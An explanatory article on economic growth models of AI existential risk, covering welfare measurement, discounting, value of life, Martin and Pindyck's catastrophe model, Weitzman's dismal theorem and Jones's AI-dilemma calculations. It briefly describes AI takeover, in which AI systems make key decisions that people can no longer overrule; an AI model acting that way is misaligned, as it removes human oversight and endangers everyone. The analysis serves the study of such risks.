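# How growth economics models existential risk from AI

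## What a growth model needs before it can include extinction

Growth economics is the branch of macroeconomics that studies why income per person rises over decades, and why it rises faster in some periods. Its models are small systems of equations in which people, machines and ideas produce output. People consume some of the output and invest the rest, and the investment determines how much the economy can produce the next year. Since about 2019, a small group of economists has added human extinction to such models, mainly with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. AI might raise incomes enormously, but it might also pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A model that includes both possibilities lets an economist calculate how much risk a given rise in income would justify, how much a society should pay to reduce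 the risk, and how quickly it should develop AI.

A textbook growth model cannot provide those answers because it includes neither a probability that everyone dies nor a value for being alive. Before adding either, an economist has to separate output from welfare.

### Output, consumption and welfare

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Output matters, on the account in Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare*, because it lets people consume things, live longer and take time off. But people do not consume all of it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write the constraint in its usual form:

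K̇ = Y − C − δK

Here Y is output, C is consumption, K is the stock of machines and other capital, δK is the amount of capital that wears out each year, and K̇ is the yearly change in the stock. Only C counts directly toward welfare. A firm that builds a factory adds to GDP at once, but nobody is better off until people consume what it produces. In some models of AI takeover (a state in which AI systems make the key decisions and people can no longer overrule them), the output goes to uses other than human consumption.

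GDP and welfare can move in opposite directions. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) considers new uses of AI that bring in revenue but harm the people who pay, such as addictive social media. He borrows estimates that imply about $53 of extra revenue per user per month and a welfare loss of $19. In one case, based on admittedly speculative assumptions about how common such activities become, AI appears to raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption.

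GDP is an even worse measure of welfare when catastrophes are possible. Suppose a plague kills a fifth of a country's people and leaves its farms and factories intact. GDP per person may well go up, since each survivor now has more land and machinery. GDP also doesn't reflect dangers that have not yet materialised. If two countries have the same output, but one is safe and the other faces a 1% chance of annihilation every year, their GDP figures will be identical until the catastrophe happens.

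### Why AI might speed growth

Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. In the standard explanation, investment in machines cannot sustain this growth by itself, because each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers is fixed. Growth therefore continues only as long as better technology makes workers more productive.

Transformative AI, which means AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people and so to automate labour fully, would remove that limit. Growiec and Prettner divide production into hardware, which does the physical work, and software, which supplies the instructions. The economy needs both. At present some of the instructions can come only from human brains, and nobody can invest in more brains the way a firm invests in more machines. Once AI can supply all of the instructions, they come from computers,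 and computers are capital. An economy that doubles its stock of computers and robots then doubles its hardware and its software together, and output becomes roughly proportional to capital:

Y ≈ aK

Such an economy has no diminishing returns, so if it invests a share s of its output, it grows at the constant rate sa − δ. Growiec and Prettner expect growth to rise towards the rate at which the world accumulates computing power, which they put at 20 to 30% a year historically. They assume that energy and chips never limit growth. They also hold that growth this fast would require an AI takeover, with the danger that brings, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the machines back.

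AI could also raise growth by helping to produce new ideas. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) assumes that computers take over part of the work of innovation and that consumption then grows at 10% a year. He calculates that this would require the number of researchers, human or artificial, to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. He chose 10% as a deliberately generous assumption about AI's effect on growth. In a more extreme version of his model, consumption becomes infinite immediately.

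### The case for slower growth

Other economists' estimates are smaller by a factor of ten or more. Acemoglu uses a theorem to estimate the productivity gain as the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on each. He treats 20% of US labour tasks, weighted by wages, as exposed to AI and assumes that firms can profitably hand over 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of 14.4%, his upper bound for the total productivity gain over ten years is 0.66%. He converts this into a rise in GDP of about 0.9 to 1.2% over the decade, or at most about 1.6% if firms invest heavily in response.

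The arithmetic is simple, but its inputs are open to doubt. The cost savings come from studies published in 2023, and the 23% comes from research on computer vision alone. Acemoglu also leaves out changes AI might make to the process of science, because he does not expect them on a large scale within ten years. But Jones gets to 10% through faster science. Acemoglu's ceiling applies to an economy that does some of its existing tasks more cheaply, and it has little bearing on one in which machines do the research.

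In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones himself thinks it distinctly possible that AI will accelerate growth, but he expects "weak links" to delay the acceleration. Production is a chain of interdependent tasks, so the worst-performing task limits the whole. A desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports one of his illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. That gain is large, but it happens only once and is far smaller than growth of 10% every year.

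The same logic applies to laboratory research. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of a research process in which one person summarises papers and another pipettes fluids into test tubes. An AI that summarises papers instantly doesn't speed up the pipetting, and the next discovery still depends on both.

Forecasters disagree about how long weak links would limit growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that, task by task, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers, so automation speeds growth by moving tasks from workers to machines. Jones says their simulations show that growth could explode, "but slowly". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, describes the economists' forecast as output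 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports that the fastest path Jones and Tonetti consider has growth of 13% by 2040, but expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. The last few tasks matter most, because if people remain essential to some of them, people will still limit growth however good machines become at everything else.

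Someone who finds 10% growth implausible can still use the risk models, because they calculate how much danger is worth accepting for a given amount of growth from AI. Assuming less growth reduces the reward but does not by itself reduce the danger. Jones suspects that weak links may even make the danger arrive sooner, because an attacker has to break only one link in a chain of dependent tasks, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system.

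### Discounting and the chance of survival

To weigh rewards against dangers, economists imagine a social planner, a decision-maker who chooses for everyone so as to make total discounted welfare as large as possible. For a constant population of N people,

W = N ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt

where u(c) is the welfare, or utility, that one person gets in a year from consuming c, and ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future welfare gets less weight. At ρ = 1%, a year of welfare a century from now counts for 37% of a year today, and an unchanging stream that lasts for ever is worth 1/ρ, or 100, of today's years. If the population grows at a constant rate n, the planner who counts everyone simply discounts at ρ − n instead.

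Economists disagree about the right discount rate. Growiec and Prettner try values from 0.2% to 5%. At 0.2%, an endless steady future is worth 500 times as much as the current year, and at 5% it is worth 20 times as much. At zero, its value is infinite, so it beats any future that ends, however late it ends and however rich people are before then. The model then has no trade-off between wealth and survival.

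Extinction enters through a hazard, m(t), which is the chance per unit of time that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. In each short interval the probability of still being here shrinks by the fraction m(t), and adding up those losses gives the survival probability:

M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

If the hazard is 1% a year for 40 years, its integral is 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, and humanity's chance of surviving the period is exp(−0.4), or about 67%. This is slightly higher than the 60% that simple subtraction would give, because each year's 1% risk applies only if humanity has survived until then. If the same hazard continued forever, the expected time to extinction would be 1/0.01, or 100 years, and extinction would eventually be certain.

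The planner multiplies each future year's welfare by both M(t) and the discount factor. When the hazard is constant, the product is e^(−(ρ+m)t), so a hazard of one percentage point reduces the value of the future as much as one more point of discounting. With ρ = 1%, the steady stream was worth 100 years without a hazard, but with a 1% hazard it is worth 1/0.02, or 50. This keeps the mathematics simple but complicates measurement, because people's observed impatience may already include some fear of death or extinction, as Growiec and Prettner note. An economist who takes ρ from behaviour and then adds m may count that fear twice.

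The planner in these models is also indifferent between the certain death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance that everybody dies, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people don't see the two as equal, and that respecting this instinct could mean accepting less risk. Growiec and Prettner add a more practical worry that the actual decision may fall to a few political leaders and heads of companies who are unusually willing to take risks.

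### Utility when death is one of the outcomes

The next ingredient is u(c) itself. Jones uses the form that most macroeconomists use, with one addition:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

The parameter γ measures risk aversion and determines how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. For someone with consumption c, an additional dollar is worth c^(−γ), so doubling consumption halves the value of the next dollar if γ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ = 2. Economists call this family of utility functions constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) because people with the same γ, rich or poor, would give up the same fraction of their consumption to avoid a gamble over a given fraction of it.

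Jones adds a constant, ū, to the utility function. In an ordinary growth problem, ū doesn't affect decisions, because the planner only compares richer lives with poorer ones and the constant cancels. When extinction is a possible outcome, the planner needs a utility for that too, and Jones sets it to zero. Zero is an arbitrary choice, since adding the same amount to the utility of the living and of the dead would change no decision. But the utility of being alive must then be positive, or the planner will prefer extinction. Without ū, and with γ = 2, that utility is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, so the planner would always prefer extinction. A large enough ū makes the utility of being alive positive.

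Growiec and Prettner solve the same problem with a different normalisation. They measure consumption in multiples of subsistence and set the constant so that utility is zero at subsistence. Jones instead chooses ū to match what people pay to avoid dying.

When γ exceeds 1, ū is also the upper limit on the utility a person can get in a year. As consumption grows, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) rises towards zero from below, so u(c) rises towards ū but never exceeds it. When γ = 1, utility has no upper limit, although it rises slowly as consumption grows.

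### What a year of life is worth

To choose ū, Jones works out what losing a year of life would cost. A person who loses the year loses u(c) units of utility. Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar of consumption, turns the loss into dollars, and dividing again by c expresses it in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) c)

The ratio v, the value of a year of life divided by what the person spends in it, is well above 1 because the first dollars of the year, which buy food and shelter, are worth far more than the last. If every dollar were as valuable as the last one, v would equal 1.

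The value of a year of life comes from the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the group pays $10 million and saves one life on average. Economists infer these sums largely from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. Jones uses $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per year of life. That is about 6 times annual consumption per person in the United States, which is around $40,000.

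That 6 is a rough estimate, and the division behind it doesn't discount the 40 years. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses the US Department of Transportation's more recent figure of $13.7 million, which would give about 8.6 by the same division. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2023) finds an average of nearly 3 for a wide set of countries since 1960.

If today's US consumption is set to 1, then v(1) = 6 implies that the constant ū is 6 when γ = 1 and 7 when γ = 2. Substituting the utility function into the definition of v(c) gives v(c) = 6 + log c for γ = 1 and v(c) = 7c − 1 for γ = 2. Both formulas equal 6 at today's consumption, but the second grows much faster as consumption rises.

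| Consumption (today = 1) | v(c) when γ = 1 | v(c) when γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.57 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 13 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 69 |
| 55 | 10 | 384 |

For v to reach 10, consumption has to rise 55-fold if γ = 1, but by only 57% if γ = 2. The difference arises because utility has a ceiling when γ = 2. A person today already has 6 of the 7 units of utility that any amount of consumption could provide, so more consumption adds little, while the dollar value of being alive to enjoy it keeps rising. Richer people will therefore be less willing to risk their lives to become richer still, and Jones's results on whether to accept the risk of AI depend heavily on which column is right.

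The evidence on γ is mixed. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1, in line with most estimates of how individuals behave. Estimates of the value of a statistical life suggest a lower γ. Trammell and Jones cite meta-analyses in which this value rises by 0.7 to 1.5% when income rises by 1%. Around today's consumption, the formulas above imply that a 1% rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by about 1.2% when γ = 1 and about 2.2% when γ = 2, so the logarithmic case (γ = 1) fits better on this measure.

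Trammell and Jones argue that utility may have a ceiling, ū, for any fixed set of goods, but that the ceiling may keep rising as people invent new ones. Nathan Rothschild, despite his enormous fortune, died in 1836 of an infection that no amount of the goods then on sale could have cured. A planner who treated ū as fixed would undervalue an AI that invented the equivalent of antibiotics. From the growth in the value of a statistical life, Trammell and Jones estimate that lifetime utility in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling under a stable utility function. But the estimate depends heavily on the interest rate. If the correct rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, the same method implies that lifetime utility fell by more than half over the period.

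## Martin and Pindyck's model: lost output compared with lost lives

Economists estimated the costs of pandemics, terrorist attacks and extreme climate change well before they modelled extinction from AI. They usually treated each catastrophe as the destruction of part of a country's output. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, use this approach to ask which threats a society should pay to eliminate when it faces several at once.

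### Catastrophes that destroy output

In their model, consumption per person grows at a constant rate g until a catastrophe strikes. Catastrophes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each one permanently cuts consumption to a fraction z of its previous level. Growth then resumes from the lower level. Utility takes the same form as in Jones's work, with γ above 1, but without the constant ū because nobody dies in the basic model.

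Martin and Pindyck measure the benefit of removing a danger by society's willingness to pay, w, which is the largest share of consumption it would give up, now and for ever, to be rid of the danger. A society that pays w is exactly as well off as one that keeps all its consumption and lives with the risk. If there is only one kind of catastrophe, this condition gives

w = 1 − [1 − λ(E[z^(1−γ)] − 1) / (ρ + (γ−1)g)]^(1/(γ−1))

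where E[ ] is the average over catastrophes of different sizes. With γ = 2 the formula reduces to

w = λ(E[1/z] − 1) / (ρ + g)

Suppose the catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year and always destroys a fifth of consumption, and that ρ and g are both 2%. Then 1/z is 1.25, and w is 0.02 × 0.25 / 0.04, or 12.5%. If the catastrophe destroys half of consumption instead, 1/z is 2 and w is 50%. The damage is two and a half times as large, but society would pay four times as much to avoid it, because losing each further dollar hurts more as people get poorer.

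The cost of prevention, τ, is also a permanent share of consumption. If society faces only one catastrophe, it should act whenever w is greater than τ.

### Why society cannot judge catastrophes one at a time

That test can fail when there are several large catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck give an example with two dates, no discounting and γ = 2. Two catastrophes will certainly strike at the later date, and each will halve consumption. Society would give up 40% of its consumption at both dates to avert one of them. It would give up only 33% if the other catastrophe did not exist. The figure is higher when both exist because the remaining catastrophe will leave society poorer, which makes the consumption it saves more valuable. Society would give up 60% to avert both, which is less than twice 40%, because each further sacrifice is more painful once it has already given up 40%.

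Suppose that averting either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes the test on its own, since 40% is more than 35%. Welfare is −5 if society does nothing, −4.62 if it averts one catastrophe and −4.73 if it averts both. It should therefore avert only one, even though the two are identical.

For the full model, they derive a general rule. It first converts the willingness to pay and the cost of each project into utility:

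B = (1−w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1−τ)^(1−γ) − 1

The benefits B add up across catastrophes, while the costs K compound. Society should choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

V = (1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

If society is already going to avert catastrophe 1, it should also avert catastrophe 2 only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁, so a more valuable first project makes a second one harder to justify.

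The rule can rank projects in unexpected ways. Suppose γ = 2 and there are three catastrophes. Society would pay half its consumption to avert A, which would cost a third of consumption. It would pay 37.5% to avert B or C, which would cost 20% each. Averting A is the best single project, with V = 1.33. Averting all three gives 1.37, but averting only B and C gives 1.41. A society that started with the best single project and worked down the list would never find that combination. In general, it has to compare every possible set, and the simple test works for each catastrophe separately only when γ = 1.

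Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven catastrophes, with ρ and g at 2%.

| Catastrophe | Arrivals per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay, γ = 2 | Willingness to pay, γ = 4 | Society should avert it when γ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 2 or 4 |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | 4 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | 2 or 4 |
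| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | 2 |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | 2 or 4 |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | 2 |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | neither |

Willingness to pay exceeds the cost in every row, but it is never best to avert all seven catastrophes. With γ = 4, the amounts society would pay to avert each one separately add up to 91% of consumption, but it would pay only 44% to avert them all together. Risk aversion also changes the ranking. A climate catastrophe is rare and severe, so a higher γ raises its priority much more than that of bioterrorism, which is ten times as frequent and far milder.

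Martin and Pindyck readily admit that their inputs are weak. Their rate for nuclear terrorism, for example, is a rounded average of two views of the chance of an attack within ten years, about 50% and about 5%. The result that catastrophes compete for the same budget holds regardless of these numbers, as long as the costs are large or there are many small ones.

### When the catastrophe kills people

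The mega-virus in the table would do most of its damage by killing people. Martin and Pindyck assume that it kills 3.5% of the population and count these deaths as a 17.5% fall in consumption, five times the death rate. Their second paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), models deaths directly. A catastrophe kills a random fraction of the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. The Spanish flu of 1918–19 was roughly like this. It killed about 4 to 5% of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on what the survivors consumed.

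Martin and Pindyck value a death using the value of a statistical life, which they set at 7 times lifetime consumption, near the middle of estimates that run from 3 to 10. Jones's figure of 6 for a year of life is similar.

With that value of a life, we can compare losing 10% of output with losing 10% of the population. Let everyone's consumption be 1 and let γ = 2, so that utility is −1/c. If everyone loses 10% of their consumption, utility per person falls from −1 to −1.11, a loss of 0.11. If 10% of people die instead, each death counts as a loss of 7, so the average loss across the original population is 0.7, more than six times as large. A catastrophe that killed no one would have to cut everyone's consumption by 41% to do the same harm.

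More generally, if a share φ of the population dies and s is the value of a life in multiples of lifetime consumption, the equivalent fall in consumption is

1 − [1 + sφ(γ−1)]^(1/(1−γ))

With s = 7, the formula gives these values:

| Share of people killed | Equivalent fall in everyone's consumption, γ = 2 | Equivalent fall, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 21% |
| 10% | 41% | 31% |
| 80% | 85% | 62% |
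| 100% | 88% | 64% |

For small disasters, the equivalent fall in consumption is several times the death rate. But for very large ones with γ = 4, a disaster that kills 80% of the population counts as less bad than one that destroys 80% of everyone's consumption. This happens because each death counts as a fixed loss, while the harm from poverty grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

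Martin and Pindyck then return to the setting in which catastrophes arrive at random. With γ = 3 and a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic about as deadly as the Spanish flu, society would permanently give up around 10% of its consumption to remove the danger. About 40% of this comes from the separate risk of deep recessions, which makes people poorer on average and so raises what they would pay. Even if a life is worth only 2 or 3 times lifetime consumption, society would pay 4 to 9% of consumption, depending on γ and how often pandemics occur. In the United States in 2018, that would have been $0.5 to $1.3 trillion a year, compared with a total budget of about $8 billion for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

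### Weitzman's dismal theorem

These calculations give finite answers only if extreme losses are rare enough. In the 2015 paper, a parameter β describes how severe a type of catastrophe tends to be, with a lower β meaning larger losses. For the answer to be finite, β has to be greater than γ − 1. The climate catastrophe has a β of 4, so γ has to be less than 5.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that such a breakdown is a general problem. Experience can't establish the probability of events far outside it, so an honest forecaster has to assign substantial probability to extreme outcomes. This gives the forecast a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls more slowly than exponentially as the size of the loss grows. The expected value of one more unit of future consumption is then infinite, which, taken literally,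 would justify almost any sacrifice today. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

A simple series shows how expected utility can be minus infinity. Take γ = 2 again, and suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a half, a 0.5% chance that it falls to a quarter, a 0.25% chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on. Utility in these cases is −2, −4, −8 and so on. Each case is half as likely as the one before it and twice as bad, so each adds −0.02 to expected utility, and the total falls without limit even though the chance of any catastrophe is only 2%. If each case were a quarter as likely as the one before, the sum would stay finite. With a fat tail, the probabilities eventually shrink more slowly than in any series like these, so expected utility is minus infinity for every γ above 1.

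Weitzman has climate change in mind. From 22 published studies and some allowance for methane escaping from thawing soils, he guesses a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. He calls these figures "unbelievably crude". Nordhaus (2010), a pioneer of climate economics, replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion.

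Another reply is that a finite value of life limits the loss. The series diverges because utility keeps falling as consumption approaches zero. But people who become poor enough die, and people will pay only a finite amount to avoid a small risk of death. If each loss in the series is capped at 7, the price of a death in the earlier example, the expected loss is 0.06, or 6% of a year's consumption.

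Weitzman accepts and uses this solution, with a parameter like the value of a statistical life that applies to the end of civilisation. In a later reply, *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he calls it the "value of statistical civilization". The limit makes the expected loss finite, but the size of the loss then depends on this parameter, which nobody knows and which can't be inferred from market prices. If the limit in the series is about 1,000 instead of 7, the expected loss rises from 6% to 20% of a year's consumption, and it would rise faster with a fatter tail.

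### Why extinction does not fit

A modeller could represent extinction as a catastrophe that destroys all output, so that z is 0. But if γ is above 1, even a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of such a catastrophe makes welfare minus infinity. Martin and Pindyck avoid this problem by leaving out such events, including nuclear war, asteroids and accidents with nanotechnology, which they describe as much less likely than their seven catastrophes.

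Treating a catastrophe as a partial loss of output also implies that growth can make up for it. A society that becomes ten times richer and then loses a fifth of its output is still eight times richer than it was at the start. Weitzman objects to this assumption even for climate change, because it lets extra consumption make up for extreme heat too easily. Extra consumption can't make up for extinction, because nobody would be alive to consume it.

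The second paper's formula at least gives a finite answer. According to the last row of the table above, killing everyone is as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 88% when γ = 2, or by 64% when γ = 4. But the reasoning behind the formula doesn't apply to extinction, because Martin and Pindyck let a dead person's utility depend on his wealth on the grounds that the wealth passes to his children or to other people, and after an extinction there are no heirs.

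The price put on a death is also unreliable at this scale, because people might pay a very different sum to avoid certain death. Martin and Pindyck cite an estimate by Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour that puts the value of a statistical life at $8.4 million but the payment to avoid certain death at only $447,000. They also concede that adding up individual values overstates what society would pay when many lives are at stake. At 7 times lifetime consumption, the lives of the US population come to about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years.

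Extinction would also prevent all future births, and Martin and Pindyck note that economists and philosophers have not agreed on how to value a larger or smaller population. Jones avoids the problem of missing heirs by assigning extinction zero utility, but his ū is still based on the same kind of evidence about small risks to individuals.

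## Jones's model of whether to accept the gamble

If extinction has a utility of zero, a planner can weigh the chance of extinction directly against higher consumption. Jones makes this comparison in two models. In the running-time model, the planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the one-off model, the planner either adopts the AI for good or never uses it, and learns at once whether humanity survives. Jones circulated both models in 2023 and published a revised version in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

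### How long to run the AI

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g and humanity faces an extinction hazard of δ a year. (From here on, δ is a risk of extinction, not the rate at which machines wear out.) Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT) and leaves humanity with a survival probability of e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If humanity survives, everyone consumes the new, higher amount for ever. Expected welfare is then

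EU = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c), with c = c₀e^(gT)

One more year of AI raises consumption by gc, and each unit of that is worth u′(c). But it also brings a further chance δ of losing u(c), the whole utility of being alive. The planner should continue as long as

g × c × u′(c) > δ × u(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) turns the right-hand side into v(c), the value of a year of life. The planner should therefore stop at the level of consumption c* where

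v(c*) = g/δ

N/ρ multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels, and neither population size nor the discount rate affects the decision. Because v(c) rises with consumption while g/δ stays fixed, a planner who accepts the gamble will eventually be rich enough that stopping is the better choice.

Jones sets g at 10% and tries hazards of 1% and 2% a year.

| Hazard while the AI runs | γ | Years of running | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
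|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At a hazard of 1%, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, up from 6 today. With log utility (γ = 1), that takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. Consumption rises 55-fold, which is roughly the gap between the United States and the poorest countries today. With γ = 2, a 57% rise in consumption is enough, so the planner stops after four and a half years. At a hazard of 2%, g/δ is 5, and a year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts, whatever γ is.

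### Other growth rates and hazards

Jones calls his two hazards "completely made up", but the result depends on which one is used. With log utility, doubling the hazard takes the planner from 40 years of AI to none. The planner rejects AI entirely once the hazard reaches 1.67%, where g/δ equals 6.

However, the total risk that the planner accepts depends on growth and the hazard only through the ratio g/δ, so Jones's formula also gives the answer for people who would choose other numbers:

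| g/δ | Total risk accepted, γ = 1 | Total risk accepted, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 33% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 50% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 59% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 61% | 2.6% |

With log utility, a safer AI leads to a higher total risk because the planner runs it for much longer. At 10% growth and a hazard of 0.5%, the planner would run it for 140 years. The total risk approaches 63% as the hazard shrinks, so the famous one-in-three figure is one point in a very wide range. With γ = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate and the hazard. A reader who rejects both of Jones's invented hazards but accepts his utility function can therefore still rely on that limit.

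The answer also depends on who decides. If γ = 2, a person with half of today's average US consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would start the AI even at a hazard of 2%. Jones suggests in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a fellow, that poor countries may be more willing than rich ones to take the risk. He also worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

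The utility function gives implausible results for the very poor. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which falls to zero at a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Below that level utility is negative, so the formula implies that a large share of the world's people would be better off dead. Jones fitted the function to an average American, and it can't be used to estimate how much risk the poorest people would accept.

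### A single gamble on permanently faster growth

In the one-off model, consumption grows for ever at 2% a year without AI and at 10% with it. Adopting the AI carries a one-time probability δ that everyone dies immediately. The planner should adopt it if

U(no AI) < (1 − δ) × U(AI)

where U is total discounted welfare. The highest acceptable δ, the risk cutoff, is therefore

δ* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI)

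This version also includes a birth rate b and an ordinary death rate m. The population grows at b − m, so the effective discount rate is ρ − b + m. Jones sets both ρ − b and m at 1%, so the effective rate is 2%.

With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the calculation is short. Utility is 7 − 1/c. The constant 7, discounted at 2% for ever, is worth 7/0.02 = 350. The part that people lose by having only finite consumption, 1/c, shrinks as consumption grows, so we discount it at 2% plus the growth rate. Without AI it is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, and with AI it is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3. Then

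U(no AI) = 350 − 25 = 325

U(AI) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

Jones also considers a singularity, in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite. This raises welfare by the remaining 8.3 to its maximum of 350, but the cutoff rises only to 1 − 325/350 = 7.1%. The gain is small because people already have most of the utility that consumption can provide, and ordinary growth of 2% would give them much of the rest. Even if the economy would never grow again without AI, U(no AI) would be 300 and the cutoff would be only 14.3%.

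| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and so prefers a γ above 1, but this is a judgement about the model's result rather than evidence about people's preferences. The LessWrong post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts measured values of γ at around 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 10.3% for 10% growth and 16.7% for infinite consumption. A moderate change in γ can therefore double the acceptable risk.

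Cutoffs also vary between versions of the work. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) later summarizes the published paper's cutoff as 2% or less for a γ of 2 or 3. Growiec and Prettner's planner faces a different kind of AI takeover and accepts far less risk than Jones's.

### Why longer lives change the answer

An AI that can raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The effective discount rate then falls from 2% to 1.5%. With γ = 2 and 10% growth,

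U(AI) = 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458

δ* = 1 − 325/458 = 29%

Almost all of the increase comes from the lower death rate. If AI halved deaths but left growth at 2%, the cutoff would still be about 26%. More consumption can only move utility closer to its ceiling, but longer lives let people enjoy that utility for more years, and nothing in the model makes the extra years less valuable. A summary of Jones's 2023 lecture for Markus' Academy, a Princeton series, describes this as a trade of "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption. To each person, dying of cancer is as bad as dying in an AI catastrophe, so a reduction in one risk can offset an increase in the other.

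*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares this kind of gamble to surgery, where a patient may accept a higher risk of dying on the operating table in return for many more years of good health. It argues that people alive today could plausibly expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. But timing matters, because a patient also has to consider whether a more skilful surgeon will become available. Jones's one-off model does not include that possibility.

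The model also leaves out medical progress without AI, since it assumes the death rate would otherwise stay at 1% forever. If medicine would achieve the same gains more slowly without AI, then AI's contribution is only to bring them sooner. The 29% figure is best read as the value of medical gains that would never happen without AI.

### The weight of future generations

In the one-off model, a planner who cares more about the distant future necessarily takes less risk only if AI does not change the death rate.

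Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, which reduces the effective discount rate without AI from 2% to 0.55%. For γ = 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption then falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. It falls because ordinary growth will eventually make people rich anyway, so a singularity would only make them rich sooner, while extinction would take away their whole future. The cutoff approaches zero as the effective discount rate does.

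If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises instead, from 30.4% to 91.2%. The effective rate with AI is now 0.05%, so a steady future is worth 1/0.0005 = 2,000 years of utility, compared with 1/0.0055 = 182 without AI. Halving the death rate therefore multiplies the value of the future by 11. Under the original discount rate, it increased that value by a third, from 50 years of utility to 67.

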